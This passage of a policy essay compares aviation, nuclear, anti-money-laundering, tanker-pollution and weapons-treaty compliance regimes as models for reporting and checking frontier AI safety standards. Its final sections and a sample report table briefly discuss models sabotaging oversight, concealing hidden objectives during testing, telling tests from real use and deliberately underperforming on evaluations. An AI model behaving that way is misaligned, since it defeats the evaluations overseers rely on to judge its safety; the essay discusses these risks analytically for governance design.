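California's SB 53 is much weaker. A large developer must describe how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into its safety framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The law does not name a standard, so a developer can choose an easy one, mention it in general terms and leave out the parts it does not follow. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about a developer's compliance with its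 own framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This makes it risky to falsely claim to follow a standard, but does little about vague claims. To turn the clause into an adopt-or-explain rule, the legislature would need to name a standard and require developers to list and justify their departures from it.

| Rule | Who reports | Standard | What a departure requires | Who judges the explanation |
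|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Convention, Article 38 | States | ICAO standards | Immediate notice; the form also has space for reasons | No approval needed |
| ILO Constitution, Article 19 | States | Conventions they have not ratified | A report on law, practice and difficulties, on request | Expert committee and annual conference, without power to compel ratification |
| UK code | Listed companies | The code's Provisions | Disclosure and reasons | Mainly shareholders |
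| EU AI Act, Articles 53(4) and 55(2) | AI developers | Approved code of practice or harmonised standard | Proof of another adequate way to comply | The Commission, which can fine the developer |
| SB 53 | Large frontier developers | None named | Nothing specific | Nobody |

Only the AI Act allows an authority to reject an explanation and punish the company for the underlying conduct. That makes it the most likely of the five to change what companies do, but it is close to direct regulation, which many governments will not accept from an international body. The UK model is more realistic for an international agreement. Each country could require its developers to adopt the standard or explain, and decide for itself whether to penalise weak explanations.

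### A sample conformity report

Suppose an international standard for pre-release safety has six measures. The standard, the developer and the details below are invented, and the status column is based on ICAO's categories.

| Measure | Status | Explanation | Next date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test whether the model can help make biological weapons | Follows | Results available to the regulator | None |
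| 2. Give outside evaluators 20 working days with the model | Less protective | They had 8 days because they started late. They may have missed faults that take time to find, so only 1,000 customers will have access until they finish. | Full 20 days by 12 March |
| 3. Require two people to approve any copying of the weights | Other means | Hardware blocks any transfer large enough to carry the weights. An outside team tried for four weeks and could not get round it. | No change planned |
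| 4. Repeat all tests every six months | More exacting | Repeats them every month | None |
| 5. Report serious incidents within five days | Follows | No incidents so far | None |
| 6. Before internal use, test whether the model can sabotage oversight | Less protective | The developer has found no test it trusts. Staff check a sample of the model's actions every day, but could miss rare sabotage. | Review on 1 June |

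A named executive would sign the report, and the developer would file it before release, as states must do before a new aviation standard applies. A regulator could then ask the developer to wait until the evaluators had finished, even if the regulator had no power to require a delay. In an open-ended report, the developer could have covered the second measure by writing that it "provides outside evaluators with appropriate access", which would be hard to disprove and give the reader almost no information.

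Customers and journalists would be tempted to turn the table into a score, such as four measures out of six. That would be misleading, because the gap in the sixth measure could matter more than everything the developer does under the other five. The score would also be the same whether a developer gave its evaluators 19 days or none.

### Difficult cases

An adopt-or-explain rule needs a standard, and frontier AI does not have a settled one. When a subject is not ready for a binding convention, the ILO's conference can adopt a Recommendation, which no state has to follow but on which all members must report when asked. Governments could do the same for AI, starting with the four obligations that CSIS found in all nine of the laws, bills and frameworks it compared, and adding measures as they reach agreement. Each version would need a date so that readers could tell which one a report referred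 to. ICAO's policy is to amend each set of standards no more than once a year. A similar limit would give developers time to adapt but might be too slow for AI.

If a law accepts several standards, a developer will tend to choose the one it already meets. It could report full conformity with the general management standard ISO/IEC 42001 and never mention the EU Code. Naming a single standard would prevent this, but American and Chinese authorities may refuse a European text. Governments could instead agree on the measures that all the accepted standards share and require every developer to report on those. If three standards had 40 measures each and shared 25, reports would be comparable on those 25 and could differ on the rest.

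Companies that write their own standard can set each requirement at a level they already meet, and would then all report full adoption without changing anything. This is a real possibility in the United States, where the companies that signed the White House accord agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They should take part, because they know the most about how their models fail, but they should not control the result. At the ILO conference, each country has two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate, and a convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast. If everyone votes, employers have a quarter of the votes, which is too few to pass or block a convention on their own. Developers could have a similar share in a body that writes AI standards.

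A developer may also depart from a standard because it has found something safer. ICAO's categories allow for this, but states choose their own category, and a developer with a weaker method would be tempted to call it "other means". The law could treat every departure as less protective until the developer provides evidence to the contrary, much as the AI Act does. But assessment takes time, and a developer might keep a worse method to avoid it. It would be better to let the developer use its method during the assessment, with the report marking the claim as unassessed. If several developers replace the same measure with the same alternative, the standard's maintainers should consider changing it.

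The rule is most likely to fail through boilerplate explanations, which let a developer depart from the standard with almost no effort. Separate boxes for the reason, the risk, the alternative and the date would help, because a reader can see at once if one is empty. Someone also needs the power to send back a report whose boxes contain only generalities. Even a well-explained departure can become routine. The FRC presents as a model the explanation given by a company that was due for an outside review of its board in 2021. The company explained clearly why changes on the board had made a review less useful, and described the internal evaluations it carried out instead each year from 2022 to 2024. By 2025 it had still not decided whether to hold the outside review. An AI rule could prevent this by making each justification expire after a year and requiring new evidence and the board's approval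 to renew it.

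## Review of reports by other states, and its consequences

A yearly deadline for renewing explanations achieves little if nobody questions the new ones. A national regulator can question a developer, but under an international agreement someone also has to question the regulator's government. States often do this through peer review, in which parties to an agreement examine one another's reports. Some regimes in aviation and finance also attach consequences to a bad result.

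| Regime | Who reviews a government | What the public sees | Worst likely consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Other parties to the convention | National reports, unless a state objects | Criticism |
| ICAO safety audits | Inspectors working for ICAO | A score for each state | A low score |
| US aviation safety ratings | The Federal Aviation Administration | Pass or fail | The country's airlines cannot add US flights |
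| Financial Action Task Force | Experts from other governments | A full report and two lists of deficient countries | Banks and investors avoid the country |

### Nuclear safety: questions without penalties

Governments negotiated the Convention on Nuclear Safety after the Chernobyl disaster, and it took effect in October 1996. Each party must assess the safety of its nuclear power plants, plan for emergencies and have a regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power. The convention states these duties as general principles and leaves the technical detail to each country. It has no inspectors or sanctions. Diplomats call it an incentive convention because it relies on regular meetings and states' shared interest in avoiding accidents to encourage improvement. A serious accident can spread radiation across borders and turn voters against nuclear power in countries that did nothing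 wrong, so governments have good reason to ask about their neighbours' plants and to accept questions about their own.

The latest review under the Convention on Nuclear Safety took more than seven months, according to the Contracting Parties' *Summary Report* (2026). Governments had to file national reports by 1 September 2025. Other parties could send written questions until 15 December, and the reporting government had until 16 March 2026 to reply. Officials then met in Vienna from 13 to 24 April, in seven groups that each combined countries with large, small and no nuclear programmes. Governments presented their reports and took more questions, and each group agreed on a written review of every country in it. The groups listed 164 challenges, 57 suggestions and 229 examples of good practice or performance. Governments describe their response to the challenges and suggestions in their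 next report, which other parties will discuss in April 2029, but face no other consequence for ignoring them.

The written questions are the most demanding part of the process. Governments received 5,481 of them, an average of 56 per party, and left only 79 unanswered. Officials who supervise similar reactors can recognise an evasive reply, which few journalists or members of parliament could do.

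Parties have found it hard to add stricter duties to the convention. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Switzerland proposed an amendment on preventing long-term contamination, which would have applied to new plants and guided upgrades to old ones. The United States and Russia were among its opponents. A diplomatic conference in February 2015 could not agree on the amendment and adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead. Under the declaration, designers of new plants should aim to prevent accidents and to avoid any release large enough to require long-term protective measures. Operators of existing plants should assess them regularly and make "reasonably practicable" improvements in good time. The declaration is not legally binding, but the parties agreed to cover it in their national reports.

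Governments that want an AI standard could do the same, since states that refuse to be bound by a measure may still agree to report on it. It is harder to establish whether the reports changed anything at the plants. In April 2026 the parties said that national reports confirmed "continued alignment" with the declaration's principles, but governments wrote those reports about themselves.

Attendance is a long-standing complaint. Eleven of the 98 parties missed the 2026 meeting, 13 filed no report and 11 others, including China, filed late. At the previous meeting, in 2023, 81 of 91 parties took part, according to *Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)*, so attendance has stayed at about 89%. None of the 13 countries that filed no report operates a nuclear power plant, which makes the missing reports less worrying than the failure of Bangladesh, which is building its first plant, to answer the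 written questions it received.

Critics also doubt that governments are candid with each other. An official who criticises another country one week may have to defend their own the next. Each group agrees its reviews by consensus, which gives the country under review a chance to soften the wording. *Lithuania’s success in implementing the provisions of the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, by the country's nuclear regulator, VATESI, reported that all participants agreed that Lithuania was properly fulfilling its obligations. That may well be true, but a process that nearly every country passes does not help outsiders find those that should have failed. The parties themselves noted that methods and results differed between groups.

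Secrecy makes this worse. Only 12 parties had put their reports on the International Atomic Energy Agency's website by the start of the meeting. The agency publishes the others 90 days after the meeting, unless a government objects to the release of its own. The organisers invited journalists to the opening session and part of the closing one, but not to the discussions of individual countries. Voters therefore cannot put much pressure on their government during the review.

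The convention is least useful when one state deliberately endangers another. At the 2026 meeting, one party said that it had lost control of a nuclear installation because of armed conflict and could only partly meet its obligations. The UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) blamed Russia's presence at the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine. Other parties could object, and some offered help, but the convention gave them no way to make Russia leave.

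### Aviation: scores and restrictions on flights

ICAO sends inspectors to see whether governments supervise aviation properly. It has audited 187 states since 1999. ICAO chooses which states to visit based on earlier results, the amount of air traffic and progress on known problems, according to its *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*. For audits from 2022 to 2024, inspectors used 790 questions about laws, staff, licensing, inspections and other parts of a government's work. They marked each applicable question satisfactory or not satisfactory, and the state's score is the percentage marked satisfactory.

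ICAO issues a finding for each question a country fails. To close the finding, the government must fix every deficiency in it and send evidence, which ICAO checks at its headquarters or on another visit. The country's score then rises. Anyone can look up a country's latest score through ICAO's *USOAP Results*.

The average score of the 159 states with results under the current system rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024. Most of the improvement was in laws, organisation, staff qualifications and guidance. The average for specific operating regulations rose from 65.8% to 74.9%, but the average for resolving safety problems rose only from 55.1% to 57.1%. Governments evidently find it easier to write rules than to make airlines fix safety problems. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) describes new training that teaches auditors to distinguish procedures that exist formally from those officials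 use in practice.

A state's audit results can also get worse. ICAO compared each state's latest audit with the one before and found that 50 had improved, by an average of 20.8 points, while 39 had declined, by an average of 15.3. ICAO concludes that states tend to improve with every new audit, but this overstates the trend, since 44% of them declined. Its backlog of unresolved findings is also growing. In 2025 it carried out 20 audits and other activities, identified 2,862 findings and closed 985.

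The evidence linking these scores to accidents is weak. ICAO compares the actual number of fatal accidents since 1975 with a projection based on the lowest accident rate before audits began in 1999. Accidents fell well below the projection, but aircraft, navigation and training also improved in those years. ICAO credits the audits only "together with other contributing factors". A better test would compare countries that ICAO audited early with similar countries that it audited later.

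Fatal aviation accidents are now so rare that the direction of change can depend on the source. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, ICAO reported that the fatal accident rate fell from 0.27 per million departures in 2024 to 0.11 in 2025. The airline association IATA (2026) counted eight fatal accidents in 2025, one more than the year before. Frontier AI would have the same problem, because a government cannot wait for enough catastrophes to tell whether its reviews prevent them.

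ICAO cannot ground an airline, but a government can keep foreign airlines out of its own airspace. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses ICAO's standards to decide which countries' airlines may expand their US services. It rates the government that supervises the airlines, not the airlines themselves, as Category 1 if it meets the standards and Category 2 if it does not. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that when the FAA downgraded Costa Rica to Category 2 after a 2018 assessment, Costa Rican airlines could keep their existing US flights but not add new ones.

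The FAA set out its procedure in a policy statement in the Federal Register (2022). At least once a year, it examines the risks in every country it has rated, using ICAO's findings among other evidence. It may raise a concern informally first. Once it notifies a government that it will reassess the country, it limits the country's US service to current levels, before inspectors reach any conclusion. The government can then correct what the inspectors find. At a final meeting, the two sides review each finding and record whether it is still open, and the FAA decides the rating. A country in Category 2 receives a plan for correcting its deficiencies and can ask for a new assessment.

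Mexico is going through this process now. In October 2026, American inspectors found 21 gaps in its safety oversight, according to The Rio Times' *US Audit Flags 21 Gaps in Mexico Air Safety* (2026), though a later Mexican report puts the number at 19. Within days of the news, the government promised its aviation regulator a bigger budget and 100 more operational staff, as Excélsior's *México refuerza regulador aéreo tras auditoría de seguridad de EU* (2026) reported. Mexico keeps its Category 1 rating for now. It plans to respond to the findings on 16 December and expects a decision in February 2027.

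The threat of a downgrade quickly got Mexico's attention, but Plano Informativo's *Desaira México alertas aéreas* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that the effect will last. The FAA's main complaints were about money, technical staff and training, and earlier audits had found the same problems. Mexico has already gone through one round of repairs, after losing its Category 1 rating in 2021 and before regaining it in 2023. Its finance ministry is also withholding part of the regulator's budget until the regulator hires specialists. The government disclosed preliminary findings during earlier audits but is keeping them confidential this time.

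When the programme began, the FAA found deficiencies in two-thirds of the aviation authorities it assessed. By 2022, 90% of rated countries were in Category 1, which the FAA cites as "broad evidence of the program's effectiveness". This comparison overstates the programme's effect because of how countries enter and leave the list. The FAA assesses an unrated country only after one of its airlines applies for US service or a partnership with an American airline, and it now removes countries after two years of inactivity. A country that gives up on the American market therefore drops out of the figures without having improved. Access to that market still strongly attracts other countries. Kazakhstan, for example, underwent a five-day audit in 2026 as a step towards US flights by Air Astana (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Completes Safety Audit of Kazakhstan Aviation System*).

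### Money laundering: lists of deficient countries

A poor review by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) can affect a country's whole economy. The G7 founded the FATF in 1989 to combat money laundering, and its mandate later expanded to include combating terrorist financing. It has about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, many of them through regional bodies.

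A review starts when the government sends information about its laws and institutions. Experts from other governments study it, then spend about two weeks in the country interviewing officials, banks and others. They grade the country's laws against 40 recommendations, and separately grade how well the system works in practice against 11 desired outcomes. Members discuss the draft and publish the final report.

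A country with serious failings usually gets a year to fix them. If it does not do enough, the FATF agrees on an action plan with the government and adds the country to its "grey list" of jurisdictions under increased monitoring. The FATF updates the list three times a year and removes a country after a visit confirms that the reforms are in place. Countries with the gravest problems, such as Iran and North Korea, go on a "black list". The FATF asks its members to apply stricter checks to dealings with these countries and, in the worst cases, to restrict those dealings.

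The grey list carries no such request. It is supposed to work through banks and investors, who may see a listed country as riskier and lend less or charge more. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, calls this market enforcement. It requires that investors trust the organisation's assessments and that the countries it monitors compete for capital. Morse compared when listed and unlisted countries adopted laws against terrorist financing that met the FATF's standards, and concluded that listing sped up adoption.

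The FATF does not choose countries at random, and a comparison of this kind has to account for that. Listed countries start with weaker laws, so they have more left to adopt. They also get an action plan, regular monitoring and often technical help, any of which could speed up legislation even if investors ignored the list. If market pressure causes the reforms, capital should become scarcer or more expensive after listing, and countries that rely more on foreign money should reform faster.

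Evidence on the first of these predictions is mixed. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. However, in the 2021 working paper *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, Case-Ruchala and Nance report results that cast doubt on the market explanation, and say that earlier findings did too. Listing could still work without a market reaction, because ministers may fear one anyway, resent appearing on a list beside their rivals, or give in to pressure from other governments.

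Banks check the FATF's lists partly because their own regulators can fine them for handling dirty money. A company that buys access to an AI model faces no comparable penalty for choosing a supplier from a badly supervised country. If the FATF lists get their power from banks, a list of countries with weak AI oversight would need laws that make buyers take it into account. If their power comes from embarrassment and diplomacy, an AI list might work without such laws, though mainly on governments that care what other governments think.

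Critics make three main complaints about the FATF. One is that a small group of mostly rich states wrote the rules and enforces them mainly on other states. In 2016, the FATF rated the United States non-compliant with its standard on identifying the real owners of companies, but never put it on the grey list. Turkey and South Africa, which are also members, have both been grey-listed, but they have far less financial power than the United States.

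Critics also complain that a country can copy a model law, get off the FATF's list and still rarely prosecute anyone. J. C. Sharman's *The Money Laundry* (2011) argues that anti-money-laundering policies spread around the world with little evidence that they reduced crime. Since 2013 the FATF has graded effectiveness separately from whether the required laws exist, which makes it harder for countries to satisfy reviewers with laws they don't enforce. But judging whether a system works requires much more discretion than checking whether a law exists.

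Lists can also hurt people who have no influence over the law. A bank may decide that a small, poor country is not worth the extra checks and close its banks' accounts. Migrants may then pay more to send money home, and charities may struggle to pay their staff. In October 2024, the FATF changed its criteria to concentrate on its own members, high-income countries, and countries with large financial sectors. The least developed countries now usually get two years to improve before the FATF considers listing them. An AI regime could avoid much of this harm by first reviewing the few states where frontier developers are based.

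### Do states need help or penalties?

Scholars have given two opposing explanations of why states keep or break their agreements. *On Compliance* (1993), by the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, argued that most states intend to do what they promise, and that they usually fall short because the agreement is unclear, because they lack money and skilled people, or because changing a law or an industry takes time. Chayes and Chayes therefore recommended reports, discussion and technical help rather than sanctions, which they thought were expensive for the states imposing them and seldom used well.

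The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states do comply with most agreements, but probably because most agreements require little. If ten governments promise to do what they were already doing, all ten will comply and nothing will change. The important measure is an agreement's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements create a greater temptation to cheat, so they need stronger enforcement.

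In the earlier example of a race between two developers, a penalty just above 1 removed the incentive to hold out. If a stricter standard raises the payoff for holding out from 4 to 6, while adopting still brings 3, the penalty has to exceed 3. Reviewers who can only ask questions may be adequate when a standard demands little of developers, but useless if it delays a valuable model by six months.

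Aviation offers evidence for both sides. The shortage of qualified technical staff is the kind of problem Chayes and Chayes had in mind, and ICAO recorded its largest improvement in that area of oversight, from 48.5% to 63.2%. Yet Mexico's regulator did not get lasting funding despite repeated findings about money and staff, and the government promised more only when its airlines stood to lose new routes. The nuclear amendment fits the argument of Downs and colleagues better, because the parties rejected a deeper, binding obligation and accepted a non-binding declaration instead.

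States probably differ in why they would fail to adopt an AI safety standard. Most governments have never supervised a frontier developer, so a review would help them more by providing test methods and experienced staff than by giving them a low score. The United States and China host most of the developers and could afford capable regulators. If they do not require developers to follow a standard, the reason is more likely to be fear of losing ground to each other than lack of skill. Downs and colleagues expect dialogue to fail in that situation.

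The United States and China would be the hardest states to penalise. The International Atomic Energy Agency can report a state that breaks nuclear safeguards to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China can each veto any sanctions against themselves. Russia stopped allowing inspections under the New START nuclear arms treaty in 2022 and suspended its participation the next year (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). In response, the United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors, but this did not bring inspections back. Other countries could refuse to buy American or Chinese models, but they would lose access to the most capable systems.

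### Reviewing governments when companies build the models

In an AI regime, other states would review governments, but their aim would be to change how companies behave. A favourable review might show only that a government has a good law. ICAO's results suggest that reviewers should pay most attention to what happens after a report arrives. They could ask how many conformity reports the regulator received, how many departures it questioned and what developers changed as a result. The answers would make it easy to spot a regulator that received 12 reports and questioned none, even if its law were a model for other countries.

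The national report should also include information from developers. The American report to the nuclear convention, NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), names two authors, the US nuclear regulator and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the country's plant operators set up after the Three Mile Island accident. An AI report could similarly include a chapter by developers, with the regulator's comments next to it. The regulator would need the final say, because companies could otherwise use the chapter as advertising.

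Federal countries would also be harder to review. In a review of the United States, federal officials would have to answer for state AI laws that they do not administer and that the current administration opposes. State regulators could attend and answer questions, but they could not commit the country to anything.

The American aviation ratings show one way to give companies an interest in their government's performance. A Mexican airline loses business when its regulator is short of inspectors, so it has a reason to lobby for a better regulator. AI developers now often lobby against safety laws. If their foreign sales depended on their government's rating, some of them might support those laws instead.

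But a penalty on a whole country also falls on its most careful companies. Suppose that a country has three developers, and reviewers give it a good rating only if all three follow the standard. As before, adopting the standard costs a developer 40, and a bad rating costs it 200 in foreign sales. A developer's adoption affects the rating only if the other two also adopt, so adopting is worth the money only if the chance that both will is above 20%. If the developer thinks each of the others is 40% likely to adopt, independently, the chance that both will is 16%, and it does better not to adopt. At 50% each, the chance is 25%, and it does better to adopt. Importing countries could solve this by exempting any developer that passes a third-party audit. That would go further than the FAA does, and further than proposals for an international body to certify whole jurisdictions.

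Freezing access at current levels would also be a heavier penalty for AI than for aviation. An airline can fly the same route with the same aircraft for years, but a developer that could sell only its existing models abroad would fall behind competitors within months. That would make the threat more effective, but it would also make governments more reluctant to carry it out and more likely to retaliate if another government did.

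Ho and colleagues propose an international AI organisation, modelled partly on ICAO and the FATF, that would set standards, help governments apply them and possibly monitor compliance. They leave open how to persuade states to take part, and expect the organisation to have trouble keeping its standards up to date. Reviews would also have trouble keeping up, because a developer might release several models in the seven months between the filing of a nuclear report and the meeting about it, and many more in the three years before the next meeting. An AI regime would do better to let governments question each other between meetings. They could send written questions whenever a developer released a major model or reported a serious incident, with replies due in 30 days, and meet once a year to discuss any unsatisfactory answers.

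## Whether reports can be checked

Governments' questions to one another are useful only if someone can check whether the answers are true. Otherwise, a developer that ignores the standard can claim to follow it and avoid the cost of adoption. This gives it an advantage over an honest competitor, which pays that cost and may also release its models later.

How easily an outsider can check a report depends largely on its subject. An act, such as running a test or dumping waste, is soon over, so a checker has to be present or rely on records. Equipment stays in place, so an inspector can look at it months later. A written procedure is easy to obtain, but finding out whether staff follow it takes interviews and logs. Outcomes are easy to check when they are frequent and measurable, such as smoke from a chimney, but a promise that a rare disaster will not happen is almost impossible to check.

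### Oil tankers

Rules against oil pollution tested two of these approaches on the same ships. After delivering their cargo, tankers used to wash some tanks with seawater, fill others with water as ballast, and discharge the oily mixture at sea. According to Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, a teaching case from the University of Oregon, an average tanker lost about 400 tons of oil per voyage this way, or 0.4% of its cargo. Tankers deliberately discharged a million tons or more a year, twice as much as accidents spilled.

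In 1969 governments agreed on limits on oil discharges from tankers, which took effect in 1978. Within 50 miles of a coast, a tanker could discharge only water that left no visible trace of oil. Farther out, it could discharge up to 60 litres of oil per mile. Its total for the whole voyage could not exceed 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity, which is less than 7 tons for a tanker that carries 100,000 tons.

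Governments also required equipment on tankers under the MARPOL treaty. Separate ballast tanks keep ballast water away from the oil. Crude oil washing cleans the cargo tanks with oil instead of seawater, so the tanker can deliver the residue with the cargo. Large tankers built before 1980 needed one of the two, those built from 1980 to 1982 needed separate ballast tanks, and later ones needed both.

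The discharge limits looked more likely to succeed. Governments had adopted them unanimously, the industry preferred them, and crews could greatly reduce discharges without new equipment by letting the oil and water separate and loading the next cargo on top of the leftover oil. The equipment rules required separate ballast tanks, which added about $5 million to the price of a tanker and brought its owner no benefit. One analyst predicted that compliance with these rules would be negligible.

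Mitchell's *Regime Design Matters* (1994) found the opposite. From 1972 to 1977, oil companies cut their tankers' discharges, but only to about three times the coming limit. Independent owners, who ran two-thirds of the fleet, discharged about thirty times the limit. These figures come from surveys that ended before the limit took legal effect, so they do not measure compliance directly. However, National Academy of Sciences studies assumed that half the world's fleet was breaking the limit in 1981, and 15–20% in 1989. Compliance with the equipment rules was much higher. Of the large tankers in service at the end of 1991, 94% of those built before 1980 and 98% of newer ones had the required equipment.

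Mitchell attributes the difference mainly to who could see a violation and act on it. Captains had to record their discharges in a book, which amounted to reporting their own offences. Aircraft could spot an oil slick but often could not link it to a ship. Inspectors in oil-loading ports could have assumed that any tanker arriving with clean tanks had broken the total limit, but a port that inspected ships risked losing business to its neighbours. An industry expert told Mitchell there was no record of any prosecution under the 1/15,000 rule. In countries that did fine tankers for illegal discharges, the average fine never exceeded $7,000.

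An owner could not secretly buy a tanker without the required equipment, because the shipbuilder, the insurer and the classification society (a private body that certifies how ships are built) would all know. A tanker that made ten trips a year for thirty years had 300 chances to exceed the total discharge limit, but only one to break the equipment rule. Ports could detain a badly equipped ship without going to court, and detention cost the owner several thousand dollars a day. In 1982, fourteen European states agreed to inspect a quarter of the ships entering their ports. All fourteen checked for the equipment certificate, although several had voted against separate ballast tanks. Owners could also see that their competitors were paying for the same equipment, and AI developers in a stag hunt need similar reassurance.

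Crude oil washing saved an owner about $9,000 per voyage, so many owners would have installed it without the rules. Separate ballast tanks are better evidence that the rules had an effect, because they cost the owner about $1,500 per voyage. American pressure helped get the equipment rules adopted. But the United States took less than 20% of the world's oil imports, so owners responding only to that pressure could have equipped just the ships that served American ports.

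Rules that are easy to check can be wasteful, and Mitchell accepts that the equipment may have cost more than the cleaner sea was worth. AI standards involve the same trade-off. A hardware limit on how much data can leave a server is easier to check than a rule against copying a model's weights, but it may also slow legitimate work.

### Declarations about weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention show what happens to declarations with and without inspection. Since 1987, members of the biological convention have been expected to send yearly reports on subjects such as high-security laboratories and vaccine plants. In most years fewer than half have done so, and no inspectors check the reports. The chemical convention legally requires declarations, and nearly all of its 193 members have filed the initial one. Its inspectors visit members' facilities, oversee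 the destruction of weapons and investigate alleged violations.

The Soviet Union belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme. Wasil and colleagues blame the lack of verification and too much reliance on self-reporting. Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention have not stopped all cheating, since Syria used chemical weapons and did not cooperate fully with inspectors. But the other members had an organisation that could investigate, and they suspended some of Syria's rights.

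The difference probably has other causes besides inspection. A military stock of chemical weapons requires tonnes of material and industrial plants, whereas a vaccine laboratory can grow a biological agent from a tiny sample. Governments may have agreed to inspections where they were easier to carry out. Frontier AI resembles both, because training a model takes huge data centres, but a thief could carry the finished model away on a portable drive.

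Commercial secrecy was also an obstacle to verifying the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected a proposed method because it might have exposed companies' proprietary information. AI developers can make the same objection to inspectors who want to see training methods, so the inspectors' access would need to be narrow enough to protect such information.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

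A government short of inspectors can require companies to hire private auditors, but an auditor has reason to please whoever pays. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire an auditor to measure their emissions in three seasons each year. On paper, an auditor who filed false readings could lose their certification, and no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

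The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, in which each plant got a randomly assigned auditor whom the researchers paid 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The other plants kept the old system, but the researchers also repeated some of their readings without warning to check their auditors' honesty.

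Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported 7% of readings above the limit, but 59% of repeat measurements were above it. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings, 73%, also fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the repeat measurements.

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from using better auditors. The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

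This is unusually good evidence that checking reports can change what companies do. But Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show whether random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements mattered most. They found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. Plants were no more likely to submit audits under the new system, and around three in ten under each system filed none in a given year.

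Gujarat's plants also had more to fear from an honest report than most AI developers do. The regulator could punish them for the pollution itself, and had cut off utilities to about a tenth of them in the year before the study. A regime that penalises only false reports would have to rely on outsiders' reactions to what developers disclose, rather than on punishment for it.

The regulator approved the reforms in 2012 and put them into practice in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which supported the study.

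### What outsiders can check about AI

The items in a typical AI safety report vary greatly in how well outsiders can check them today:

| Report item | Can an outsider check it today? |
|---|---|
| The developer has a safety framework and an executive has approved it | Yes, from the documents |
| Staff follow the framework | Partly, with access to logs and staff |
| Compute used in training | Mostly, if the data centre shares its records |
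| Evaluations run before release | Mostly, if the developer kept the logs and the exact version of the model |
| Security controls | Hardware yes, staff habits only partly |
| No serious incidents occurred | Poorly, if the harm stayed inside the company |
| The model can perform a particular dangerous task | Yes, by getting it to do so |
| The model cannot perform that task | Partly |
| The model has no hidden objectives | No |

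Published documents are the easiest to check, and researchers have compared versions of developers' frameworks to find unannounced changes. An auditor checking whether staff ran a promised test needs the test's settings, its raw results and the time it ran, and preferably a chance to rerun it.

Security is harder to verify. An auditor can confirm that a server has a device that blocks large transfers, and can hire hackers to try to get round it. If the hackers succeed, they have found a weakness, but if they fail after four weeks, a foreign intelligence service might still succeed after a year. A report should therefore include who attacked the system, for how long and with what access, because calling a model "secure" means little without those details.

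### What tests of behaviour can establish

Evaluators mostly study a model from the outside, by giving it tasks and recording what it does. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that such tests are good evidence for some claims and inadequate for others. Tests can show that a model has an ability, such as writing working attack code, because the model demonstrates it. They can also measure bias, or robustness under specified conditions. But they cannot show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing leaves the same record as a model that has none.

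Tests leave some doubt even if a model behaves the same way in them as in real use. Suppose an evaluator runs 3,000 tests and sees no dangerous response. By a standard statistical rule, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true rate of dangerous responses is below one in 1,000, if the tests are a random sample of real use. A model that answers a million daily requests could still give almost 1,000 dangerous responses a day. In practice the tests are not a random sample, and Seth and Sankarapu cite research in which models distinguished tests from real use.

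*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes an argument by a researcher named Righetti that a model with a low score on a test for dangerous abilities is probably safe in that respect, but one with a high score is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions well without being able to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti suggests more convincing tests, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts can do more with the model's help. But a low score may not show that a model is safe, because the model could underperform on purpose.

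Scholefield and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, has said evaluations cannot currently certify that a system is safe. A conformity report should therefore require the developer to state which tests it ran, on which version of the model, with how much effort and with what results, because an auditor can check those answers. A developer asked whether its model is safe will say yes, and nobody will be able to disprove it.

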